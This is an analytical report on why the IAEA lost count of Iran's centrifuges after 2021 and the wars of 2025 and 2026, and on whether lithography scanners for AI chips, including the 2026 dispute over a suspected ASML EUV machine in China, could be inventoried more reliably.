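Inspectors remained in Iran after 2022. The basic safeguards agreement still gave them access to the enrichment plants, where they kept counting the installed centrifuges. They last checked Fordow on 10 June 2025, but they had last verified centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021. For more than four years, they could therefore see centrifuges arrive at the plants without knowing how many Iran had built.

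This became a practical problem in the summer of 2024. Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024) recorded in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that in about three months Iran installed ten cascades of IR-2ms at Natanz and eight cascades of IR-6s at Fordow, which lies deep under a mountain. Fordow had previously held only two IR-6 cascades. They calculated that with ten, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in about five and a half months from natural uranium, or within days from Iran's existing stock of 60% enriched uranium.

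Iran had stopped declaring its centrifuge production, so the agency had no verified history for the new IR-6s. It could not say which workshop had made them, or how many more Iran had made and kept elsewhere. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Iran had just made the IR-2ms at Natanz or had taken them from a secret store. They suggested that Iran, which now had far more IR-2ms than before the deal, might have built many of them before 2016 and concealed them from the original inventory.

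The number of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz does not mean the baseline was wrong. Natanz had 5,394 of them in August 2024. Iran had put about 1,000 in storage in 2016, which leaves about 4,400 to explain. Iran could have built those between February 2021 and August 2024 at an average of about 105 a month. The available evidence does not show whether it built them then or earlier, but a continuous record of production would have.

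The speed of the installation suggests that Iran already had a stock of finished machines. Eighteen cascades hold about 3,070 centrifuges, so Iran was installing about 1,000 a month, but over the next six months it added only about 460 a month. If its workshops made between 260 and 460 a month that summer, at least 1,700 of the new machines must have come from a stock that inspectors had not counted.

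Iran and the agency issued a joint statement on restoring the cameras in March 2023, but by August 2024 they had made no new progress on installing them at centrifuge workshops. Iran also said it would hand over the old recordings only if other states lifted their sanctions. In late 2023, it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it planned to replace the IR-1s in six Fordow cascades with IR-6s and to open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The change at Fordow alone would have required about 1,000 more IR-6s, so Iran either had them already or expected to make them soon. Inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June, but Israel began its attacks that morning and the visit never took place.

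The attacks, which the United States later joined, continued until 24 June. When they began, the three enrichment plants that Iran had declared earlier contained more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The strikes also hit sites where Iran made centrifuge parts. They hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, and they destroyed two buildings at Karaj.

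Satellite images cannot show how many centrifuges survived underground or whether Iran had taken some away. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* said some centrifuges had probably survived. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) still listed the number of centrifuges that Iran had built but never installed as an unanswered question.

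The agency pulled its inspectors out for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium and its "inventories of centrifuges and related equipment". New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

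In June 2026 the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or say whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing the machines. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes.

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's next report, dated 13 November, described little change. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but no other Iranian facility since the June 2025 war, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran told the agency it would not discuss inspections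 while the American president was threatening further attacks. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for resuming inspections.

The enrichment plant at Isfahan featured most prominently in the November report. Seventeen months after Iran had declared the plant, the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network targeted in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Uncounted centrifuges would matter most in a plant like this, whose exact location is unknown.

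When the Board met on 19 November, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. His argument has force for the uranium stock and the bombed plants, which inspectors were still visiting days before the attacks. It does not explain why the agency lost track of centrifuge production, because Iran had ended the agency's access to that production in 2021 and 2022.

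### Why the agency cannot restore the count

In September 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium that summer, and said this "urgently needs to be addressed". It also reported that it "will not be able to restore" continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, which it had lost some years before.

By contrast, inspectors have a recent figure for the uranium. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the war began, and they had verified 432.9 kg of it. If Iran now showed them the material, they could weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the result with their estimate, so a shortfall of 50 kg would be obvious.

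Inspectors have no total for the centrifuges Iran has built. If Iran opened a store of 5,000 advanced machines, inspectors could number them all within a month and still not know how many more Iran had built. The last verified inventory dates from February 2021, and to update it they would need a record of everything Iran has made since then. No such record exists for most of that time. A lost count of lithography scanners might be easier to rebuild, since there are far fewer of them.

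| Period | Agency's evidence on production of tubes and bellows | What renewed access could add |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Declarations, counts, recordings | Little, because the agency already has the record |
| February 2021 – June 2022 | Recordings that Iran kept, with a gap at Karaj | The surviving recordings, if Iran still has them |
| June 2022 – June 2025 | None from workshops, only counts of installed machines | Iran's own records and physical traces |
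| Since June 2025 | Satellite images | Iran's own records and physical traces |

Even a complete set of recordings from 2021 and 2022 would not cover the three years before the war, when Iran installed most of its advanced centrifuges.

### How many centrifuges could be missing

Inspectors' counts of installed machines set a minimum for production. Iran had nearly 10,600 advanced centrifuges (all models newer than the IR-1) at its enrichment plants in August 2024. By February 2025 it had 13,355, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. Iran must have built at least that many, plus any that had broken. Total production could have been higher, because the counts would miss any machines in hidden storage.

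The IAEA could have used the tools to calculate a maximum for tube production. If Iran had ten winding machines and each could wind two tubes a day, it could make no more than 20 tubes a day. But the agency has not monitored the tools since 2022, and Albright and colleagues warn that Iran has shown it can move them secretly to undeclared sites. The carbon fibre no longer helps either, since the IAEA (2025) reports that it can no longer verify whether Iran has made its tubes from fibre that meets the agreed specifications.

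The size of the gap therefore depends on assumptions. A simple balance shows how:

H = S + P × T − L − I

In the calculation below, H is the number of advanced centrifuges outside the inspectors' count, S is the number Iran had in February 2021, and P is its average monthly production since then. T is the number of months, L is the number of machines lost to breakage, and I is the number installed where inspectors could see them. From February 2021 to February 2025, T is 48 and the final value of I is 13,355. S is assumed to be 1,000, roughly the number of IR-2ms that went into storage in 2016. The true value of S is not public and was probably somewhat higher, but the main uncertainty is P.

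| Average production per month | Uncounted machines if none broke | Uncounted machines if one in ten broke |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | about 100 | impossible |
| 300 | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| 350 | about 4,400 | about 2,700 |
| 460 | about 9,700 | about 7,400 |

The lowest rate, 260 a month, is close to the minimum, since Iran had to make about 257 machines a month to install 13,355. If one in ten broke, the minimum rises to about 288, which makes 260 impossible. The highest rate is the pace at which Iran installed new machines between August 2024 and February 2025. It is consistent with the installed counts but may overstate the average, because some of those machines probably came from stock and production may have been slower in the early years.

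The result is very sensitive to small errors in the monthly production rate. An analyst who underestimates production by 20 centrifuges a month, less than one a day, would miss 960 over 48 months. That is more than the 900 or so IR-6s that Iran would need to make one weapon a year from natural uranium. If Iran started from its stock of 60% enriched uranium, Albright and colleagues considered three or four secret cascades sufficient, or about 520 to 700 machines. Iran could have set that many aside by diverting 11 to 15 a month over the same period.

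The balance also leaves out loose parts. Besides the tubes inside uncounted machines, Iran might have others in storage that have not yet been fitted with bearings and casings. The JCPOA's inventory would have included these tubes, but a count of installed machines cannot.

Since June 2025 even the lower end has been uncertain. Iran had built at least 13,355 machines, but nobody outside Iran knows how many of them the bombs destroyed. Iran may also have built more since then. Strikes on three workshops make large-scale production less likely but do not rule out work at a site inspectors never knew about.

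### Did the method fail?

This history can be read as a failure of the method. Iran ended the monitoring with eight days' notice. It held the most important recordings, one of which disappeared, and later used the rest to bargain over sanctions. Its tools and skilled workers had stayed in the country throughout, so production could speed up as soon as monitoring stopped. By 2024 Iran had thousands of new centrifuges, so even an accurate list of rotor tubes from early 2021 was of limited use.

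The other reading is that the monitoring worked for as long as Iran allowed it. Between 2016 and early 2021 the agency had Iran's declarations and monitored the parts and tools, and its published reports do not record a missing rotor. Inspectors quickly noticed when the system began to break down and could identify which recording was missing and from which camera. Iran stopped cooperating because the United States left the deal and Iran no longer got the sanctions relief it had been promised, which better seals would not have prevented.

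The second reading fits the first five years better, though Albright and colleagues raise the possibility that Iran hid IR-2m centrifuges before 2016. If it did, the count was wrong from the start, but Iran could also have produced those machines after 2021.

The collapse after 2021 exposed weaknesses in the design, some of which the drafters could have reduced. If the cameras at Karaj had sent encrypted pictures to Vienna every day, the agency would have had the recordings up to the day Iran cut it off, and the attack could not have destroyed them. The count of parts also had a weaker legal basis than other inspections. It rested on the JCPOA alone, which Iran treated as voluntary. The uranium accounts and the visits to enrichment plants rested on a separate safeguards agreement, which the agency says Iran cannot suspend, and those inspections lasted four years longer, until the war. A stronger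 legal basis might have kept the centrifuge count going longer too, though the safeguards agreement did not bring inspectors back after June 2025.

### What a new baseline could recover

If Iran readmitted inspectors with the access they had in 2016, the inspectors could begin a new inventory at once and, from then on, could again detect when a listed part went missing. By monitoring the tools and the carbon fibre, they could also estimate how many new rotors Iran could make.

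Inspectors could also try to reconstruct the missing years. The old recordings, if Iran has kept them, would cover some of the production up to June 2022. For later production, inspectors would have to compare indirect evidence such as workshop logs, purchases of fibre and steel, wear on mandrels, and interviews with staff. If Iran declared 15,000 rotors but had bought enough fibre for 25,000, it would have to explain the difference. Such checks could narrow the range in the table above but not reduce it to a single number, because Iran controls the logs and could have bought some of the fibre secretly.

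The bombing has made this work much harder. Iran could attribute almost any shortfall to the strikes. If inspectors could not find 3,000 spare IR-6s listed in Iran's records, Iran could say they had been in a hall at Natanz that collapsed. Inspectors would then have to dig out the hall and match fragments of carbon-fibre tube to machines, and many rotors may have shattered too badly to count.

Accounting for Iran's uranium would make the missing centrifuges less dangerous. Hidden centrifuges are most useful to Iran if it can feed them uranium already enriched to 60%. If inspectors found and secured the whole stock, a secret plant would have to start from natural or low-enriched uranium that Iran had also hidden. The plant would then need more centrifuges or more time, and either would give other governments a better chance of finding it.

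## Are scanners easier or harder to count than centrifuges?

The Iran deal covered every stage of enrichment, from the tools that shaped centrifuge rotors to the uranium that came out of the cascades. Each stage has a rough counterpart in chipmaking.

| Iran deal | Chipmaking | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | AI chips | The product that an agreement aims to limit |
| Gas centrifuge | Lithography scanner | The machine that nobody can do without |
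| Rotor tubes and bellows | Optics and light source | The parts of the machine that are hardest to make |
| Flow-forming and filament-winding machines | Tools that polish, coat and measure lenses and mirrors | The equipment that makes those parts |

The analogy is weakest between uranium and chips. Iran can feed enriched uranium back into its centrifuges, so a stock enriched to 60% makes every hidden centrifuge more dangerous. A finished chip cannot go through a scanner again to become a better one, so a hidden scanner has to start from a blank wafer every time. But inspectors would lose a cross-check they had in Iran, where they could compare the centrifuges' capacity with the uranium they had weighed. Blank wafers go into every kind of chip, and no agency keeps accounts of them.

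Centrifuges in a cascade only separate isotopes. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, whether the chip is for a phone or an AI data centre, so finding one in a factory reveals less about its owner's plans.

A rotor usually stays in one centrifuge until the machine fails. But engineers remove scanner modules for repair and may later install them in different scanners, so a module can outlast the scanner it came with.

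The tools used to make the parts differ mainly in where they are. Iran's flow-forming machines were in Iran, under inspection. ASML's optics come from specialist suppliers, mainly Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. Inspectors who monitored the tools at these suppliers could work out how many scanners ASML could build, but they would learn nothing about optics made in China.

### Numbers, prices and makers

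| | Iranian centrifuges | EUV scanners | DUV immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 20,000 at three plants in June 2025 | A few hundred worldwide | Well over 1,000 worldwide |
| Size | 1.6 to 2.1 m tall, 20 to 30 cm wide | About the size of a bus | Smaller, but still a large installation |
| Average price in 2025 | No open market | €242 million | €79 million |
| Makers | Iran's own workshops | ASML | ASML and Nikon |
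| Identification | Inspectors number the parts | Maker's serial number | Maker's serial number |
| Moving one | Easy | A project for specialist installers | A project for specialist installers |
| Failure | Often destroys the rotor | Engineers replace the faulty module | Engineers replace the faulty module |
| Service life | About 1% of working IR-1s replaced per year in 2017 | More than 20 years expected | More than 20 years |
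| Servicing | Iran's own staff | Mostly ASML | Mostly ASML, with customers' engineers |

Scanners are easier to count on most of these points. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It delivered its first EUV scanner for volume production in 2018. If it had sold 53 a year from then on, as it did in 2023, the total by the end of 2025 would be 424. Early sales were much lower, so the real total is smaller, and inspectors could visit every machine in a year.

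The table below shows ASML's sales by type. Dry ArF scanners use the same 193-nanometre light as immersion machines but no water. KrF and i-line scanners use longer wavelengths, 248 and 365 nanometres, and print coarser layers.

| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 53 | 44 | 48 | €242 million |
| DUV immersion | 125 | 129 | 131 | €79 million |
| Dry ArF | 32 | 28 | 16 | €27 million |
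| KrF | 184 | 152 | 78 | €13 million |
| i-line | 55 | 65 | 54 | €6 million |
| All scanners | 449 | 418 | 327 | |

The other two established makers are Japanese. Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) forecasts sales of 238 chip lithography machines in 2026, made up of 169 i-line and 69 KrF machines. A list therefore needs to include Canon only if it covers every kind of scanner.

Nikon makes immersion scanners, but very few. It sold three in the year to March 2025, including used machines, according to its *2026年３月期 第１四半期決算関係データ〔IFRS〕* (2025). The following year it sold 22 new and five refurbished machines of all types, according to its *Financial Results for the year ended March 31, 2026* (2026). None was an immersion scanner, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. That may change, because Nikon (2026) says several major chipmakers have made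 specific inquiries, mainly about two models, an immersion scanner for the most critical layers and a new dry ArF scanner. A register of immersion scanners would need Nikon's records as well as ASML's from the start, partly because Nikon was once a serious rival and some of its older machines may still be running.

### How much one missing scanner matters

An inspector can tolerate missing far fewer scanners than centrifuges, because scanners are few and each one produces a lot. Most of the figures needed for a rough estimate are in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls. The report covers the class of chips the industry calls 7 nm, which Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, produces without EUV.

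One immersion scanner running day and night at 275 wafers an hour makes about 2.4 million passes a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest layers take two to four exposures each, so a wafer needs roughly 100 passes. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon in its AI processors. Suppose a wafer holds 60 of these large dies and only one in five works, which is the think tank's lowest figure for SMIC's newer 5 nm process. Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, or 13 million passes.

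Six immersion scanners running at full speed, or about a dozen at half speed, could provide enough lithography capacity for Huawei's entire target. This estimate is crude, because a factory also needs many other tools and would use cheaper scanners for its coarser layers. Still, a 1% error in counting a fleet of 1,000 immersion scanners could leave out 10 of them, nearly the dozen needed at half speed. In Iran, by comparison, a secret plant would need about 900 IR-6s to produce enough material for one weapon a year from natural uranium.

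### Dependence on the maker

Iran built and repaired its own centrifuges, so no foreign company knew how many were running. Scanner owners depend much more on the maker. ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff, stores spare parts near its customers and fills more than 99% of requests for them within 24 hours. When a customer wants to move a machine, ASML offers to plan the job, send installers and rent out the special tools. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales.

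It is less clear how long a scanner would last without this help. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, cites one industry expert who says ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. It adds that only ASML can do the specialised maintenance on immersion scanners. This second claim seems too strong, since ASML teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines at training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan. A Chinese factory with trained staff and a store of parts could probably keep some scanners going for a good while, though with more breakdowns.

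These service visits are valuable for a register even if owners could manage without them. An engineer who services a scanner twice a year knows where it is, whether it works and which modules are inside. ASML charges for some light-source maintenance by the number of light pulses fired, so it already measures how much those machines are used. The IAEA had to install its own cameras to get comparable information about Iran's workshops.

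Export policy may make scanners harder to track. Both think tanks want the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing immersion scanners in China that can make advanced chips, and CNAS expects a ban to significantly degrade the fleet within a year. A ban would also end visits by ASML's engineers. Chinese factories would turn to independent technicians and salvaged parts, and ASML would gradually lose track of the machines. Governments that want both a servicing ban and a reliable register would have to send inspectors in place of the engineers.

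### Resale, refurbishment and scrap

Adding up ASML's annual sales overstates the number of lithography machines because it counts resold machines at least twice. Of the 327 machines that ASML sold in 2025, 27 were used, as were 38 of the 418 it sold in 2024, according to ASML (2026). The company has refurbished and resold more than 600 machines over the years.

ASML books the revenue from a newly introduced model only after the customer has accepted it on site, so a scanner may be in a factory before it appears in the sales figures. A register would have to use delivery dates and serial numbers instead.

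*Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, describes how ASML buys back a used scanner, reconditions the whole machine or individual parts at a site in the Netherlands, Taiwan or the United States, and sells it to another chipmaker. ASML may also take an outdated machine apart and use its modules in newer ones. In a typical year it refurbished about 30 machines, 20 to 25 of them from the old PAS family, whose PAS 5500 model came out in the early 1990s. As of 2023, ASML had refurbished only DUV machines.

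Most of this trade therefore involves scanners that are too old to matter for AI chips, and ASML has records of it. Sales between chipmakers or through dealers are harder to track. ASML has no general duty to buy its machines back, and a customer may sell to someone else. If the new owner never asks ASML for parts or service, the company's records may still show the scanner at its old address. An agreement could close this gap by requiring both buyer and seller to report every transfer, as Iran had to report each change in its stock of rotors.

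Lithography machines are rarely scrapped. According to Powers, about 95% of those ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and these numbered more than 5,000 at the end of 2022. Sales since then suggest about 6,000 by the end of 2025. If ASML had sold its machines evenly over the 30 years, their average age would be 15, and a loss of 5% would mean that about one in 300 went out of use each year, or 20 a year in a fleet of 6,000. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because sales have grown and the average machine is therefore younger than 15. Inspectors could still attend every scrapping in person, which would have been far more work with thousands of broken centrifuge rotors.

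### Is it still the same scanner?

An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 parts, many of which will be replaced during its life. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and from its own factories, and it also harvests parts from customers' retired machines. After 20 years a scanner may still have its original serial number but a different light source, electronics and wafer stage (the moving table that carries the wafer).

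Suppose a dealer buys three old immersion scanners and strips one to repair the other two. The register should now show two working scanners and one scrapped. But the stripped machine's lens may still be good. If the dealer later finds a used stage and laser to go with it, the lens could end up in a working scanner that is not on any list.

The simplest rule would tie a scanner's identity to its frame, because the frame rarely changes. Under this rule, though, an empty frame still counts as a scanner, and a lens removed from its frame is no longer tracked. Tying identity to the projection optics avoids both problems, since no scanner can print without them, but an ordinary lens repair would look like the replacement of a whole machine. The Iran deal listed rotor tubes separately from centrifuges, so a tube still counted after it left its casing. A scanner register could do the same for the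 frame and the few modules that are hardest to replace. Each would have its own number, and the register would record which modules were in which frame. Tracking 1,000 scanners with five listed modules each would take 6,000 entries, about a quarter of the number of rotor tubes in the hypothetical ledger for the working IR-1s and spares at Natanz.

Upgrades are harder to deal with because they can change a scanner's output without changing any number marked on it. ASML's NXE:3800E, a current EUV model, exposes 220 wafers an hour at full specification, 37% more than the previous model. ASML delivered some of these machines below that speed and upgraded them later in customers' factories. ASML says it did so many of these upgrades in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from selling machines to working on installed ones. If a country has 100 scanners and an upgrade makes each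 one 10% faster, it gains the capacity of ten more, but inspectors will still count 100.

Other upgrades improve precision. ASML sells packages that let older scanners make finer generations of chips. A key measure is overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up one pattern with another. Repeated patterning only works if the exposures fit together. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of software that could unlock such abilities. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports of upgrades through the grey market.

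The Iran deal had a similar weakness, because a count of centrifuges would not have shown whether Iran had made them spin faster. A scanner agreement could reduce the problem by recording each machine's speed and overlay with its serial number and by requiring notice of upgrades. Inspectors could test the speed during a visit, but an owner could install software that unlocks higher speeds after they left, so the recorded figures would be much less dependable than the count.

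### EUV only, or immersion scanners too?

| List covers | Machines worldwide | Established makers | Machines in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | A few hundred | ASML | None legally sold |
| EUV and DUV immersion | Well over 1,000 | ASML, Nikon | Several hundred |
| All scanners | About 6,000 from ASML alone | ASML, Nikon, Canon | No public total |

An EUV list would be short, and nearly all the information would come from one company. But it would leave out SMIC, which was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese factory needs 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as Taiwan's TSMC, which has EUV, and that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. Huawei and SMIC have accepted the extra machine time and expense. Under an EUV-only list, China would have no machines to declare, while Taiwan,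 South Korea and the United States would have to open their most advanced factories to inspectors.

Adding immersion scanners would make the list several times longer. ASML's older immersion models, from the NXT:1950 to the NXT:1980, account for about 1,000 machines, and the newer models and Nikon's would add more. The number in China is uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute says only that China has "several hundred", and estimates that it bought close to 90 in 2024 alone, based on 70% of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold that year. CNAS also gives China's share as 70%. Neither think tank has a list of machines, and the estimate is off if the 70% refers to money instead of units. Estimates like these may be good enough for an argument about export controls, but they could not serve as a baseline for an agreement in which a dozen scanners matter.

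Many of these machines never print an AI chip. Chipmakers also use immersion scanners for memory, phones and many other products, so the wider list would bring inspectors into factories with no part in AI. Listing only scanners above a performance threshold would shorten it. For export controls, the American Enterprise Institute proposes thresholds based on wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion capability, which would cover the more capable immersion machines and exclude others. An overlay threshold would be risky for a register, because an upgrade can move a machine past it without any visible change. Listing every immersion scanner would be safer, because an inspector can see whether a machine has the plumbing for water under its lens, and no software update can add that to a dry scanner.

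Dry, KrF and i-line scanners could stay off the list with little loss. Factories need them for the coarser layers of advanced chips, but these scanners cannot print the finest layers in practical volumes. Including them would add thousands of old machines and all of Canon's production to the list.

Ownership also complicates the count in China. According to CNAS, export rules bar the most advanced immersion scanners from the whole country but bar less advanced ones only from named companies. A blacklisted company can get one of these from a company that isn't blacklisted, and Huawei's network of affiliates makes this a real risk. The register would have to record who uses each scanner and where, as well as who bought it.

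### Rebuilding a lapsed count

The IAEA cannot restore its count of Iranian centrifuges because Iran made them itself, at a rate that nobody outside the country knows. For scanners that a country imports, the seller knows the number. Inspectors who came back after a gap of several years could use a simple balance:

missing = old baseline + deliveries − exports − confirmed scrap − machines found

Suppose a country had 400 immersion scanners when inspections stopped. The makers' records show it received 60 more during the gap. It exported five and can prove it scrapped two, so inspectors should find 453. If they find 450, three are missing, and the makers can supply the serial numbers, delivery addresses and last service dates. Unlike with Iran's centrifuges, no one has to assume a production rate.

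Counting would work best for EUV scanners because there are few of them, ASML made them all, and their owners still rely heavily on the company. ASML drew up a list of its EUV machines in 2026, during the dispute over a suspected one in China. Immersion scanners bought new from ASML should also be fairly easy to account for, as long as the company keeps servicing them.

Inspectors could use the makers' records to count immersion scanners that have changed hands privately, but the records may not show where those machines are. Inspectors would have to search for each one, starting with its last known owner. A scanner assembled from salvaged modules may not appear in the records unless the old register also listed the modules. A recount also couldn't show what a machine had been able to do during the gap in inspections. An owner could have upgraded it, used it for three years and restored the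 old settings before the inspectors returned.

The balance also fails for scanners a country builds itself. SMIC has tested an immersion machine from a Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, and if such machines go into regular production, no foreign seller will have a record of them. Inspectors would then have to estimate how many the workshops had made without monitoring, as they now do for Iran's centrifuges.

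## What does the 2026 dispute over a suspected EUV machine in China show?

American officials suspected that one of ASML's EUV scanners had reached China, so in June 2026 the company had to tell governments where its controlled machines were, much as Iran did in 2016. ASML answered with a count, and no independent body appears to have published a check of it. The episode therefore shows how far a seller's own list can settle such a suspicion.

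### The allegation and ASML's answer

According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Bloomberg broke the story on 19 June. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith, and cited exports of EUV-related equipment. They declined to produce evidence because the information was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof that a machine was in China.

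ASML denied the claim the same day, saying it had never shipped China an EUV machine or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

The count came from an internal ASML presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which Bloomberg described. The presentation lists 314 machines in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including the 26 retired ones. Some news summaries give only the figure of 314 working machines, but an inspector would have to account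 for all 340.

Neither article explains how ASML compiled the list, but both say the company relies on data that working scanners send it continuously, so it can notice an interruption or unusual activity. It also relies on customers needing its help to take a machine apart, move it and install it again.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and could have checked the list itself. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to argue that the Netherlands enforces its controls strictly. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not currently investigating the allegation. A civil servant's note from the next day, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described Bloomberg's article as sharing "rumours" about EUV technology in China.

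In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they had none at the time. He agreed with the questioner that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls, but he would not say whether the United States had shared any information. The public therefore cannot tell whether the Dutch government saw the American evidence and found it weak, or never saw any.

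The US government does not appear to have published any evidence since. In late July, a market report from the stock exchange operator Euronext (2026) still described EUV tools as something China could neither make nor obtain. By October the public argument was about the MATCH Act, an American bill that would block sales of DUV scanners to China and restrict the servicing of those already there. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that ASML's finance chief had warned the law would speed up China's development of competing machines.

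### Could a whole scanner disappear?

*How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in very large cargo planes, and then needs a long installation, calibration and regular servicing.

To get an EUV machine to China, someone would have to take it from ASML's factory or a customer's, pack it, fly it out on several aircraft and reassemble it. The customer would be missing a machine from its production line. ASML would see the machine's data link stop and would no longer receive requests for parts. A thief would need many people at both companies to keep quiet, or a very convincing cover story.

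This is a strong case against the theft of a working scanner, though parts of it are weaker than they seem. The scanner's weight makes secrecy difficult, but ASML regularly flies these machines around the world, so cargo handlers would have no particular reason to question another shipment with plausible papers. The need for servicing suggests that a stolen scanner would soon run badly, but Chinese engineers could learn a great deal from one even if it never printed a wafer.

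Retired machines are harder to track than working ones, because they no longer send data and nobody at a factory would notice one missing. According to the news aggregator AI Directory, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that every machine is either in monitored use or has been dismantled and returned to the company. If so, the evidence for the 26 retired machines is ASML's own paperwork and whatever it still has in storage.

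Many industry experts told The Economist that a complete ASML machine in China was highly unlikely, and the public evidence supports them. But some people who had heard the American briefing called the allegation "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Some experts also thought components might have reached China through suppliers or other third parties.

### What an inspector would add

ASML's list is a declared inventory, like Iran's first list of rotor tubes and bellows before IAEA inspectors had checked it. ASML, the company under suspicion in the scanner dispute, wrote the list, holds the records behind it and operates the data link.

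Neither ASML nor the US government is a neutral judge of the list. ASML has good reasons to keep accurate records, since it has to service the machines and answer to export authorities. But it also has a lot to lose from a bad result, because it expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang, and American politicians were already pressing for tighter controls. Some European officials and executives suspect that the US government wants to push ASML into moving business to the United States, The Economist reports.

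An inspector would first ask for a list of the machines, with each one's serial number, model, owner, building and condition. The two reported categories, in operation and retired, may be too few. Tom's Hardware says that SMIC once bought an EUV machine that has never left the Netherlands. A press photograph in Liu's article shows a partly assembled EUV machine at Imec, a Belgian research laboratory, in March 2026. ASML could have sold SMIC's machine to someone else, and Imec's could have been running by June. But 314 and 26 add up to 340, so no machine is reported as in storage, in transit or under assembly. An inspector would ask how ASML had counted such machines.

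The next step is to identify each scanner independently of ASML's data link, which shows only that equipment is reporting under a particular machine's identity. An inspector on site can read the number on the plate attached to the scanner's frame and compare it with the factory record. A second number, for instance on the projection optics, would guard against someone moving the plate to another frame.

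Inspectors often save effort by checking a random sample, but that works badly when a single missing item matters. If one of 340 machines is missing, the chance that a sample includes it equals the share of machines in the sample:

chance of detection = machines visited / 340

Thirty-four visits give a 10% chance of detection. A 95% chance takes 323 visits, so inspectors might as well make all 340, which would take 34 weeks at ten a week. With centrifuges, inspectors have to worry that an owner is showing them the same machine twice. They would have little reason to fear this with scanners, which can't be moved to another factory overnight.

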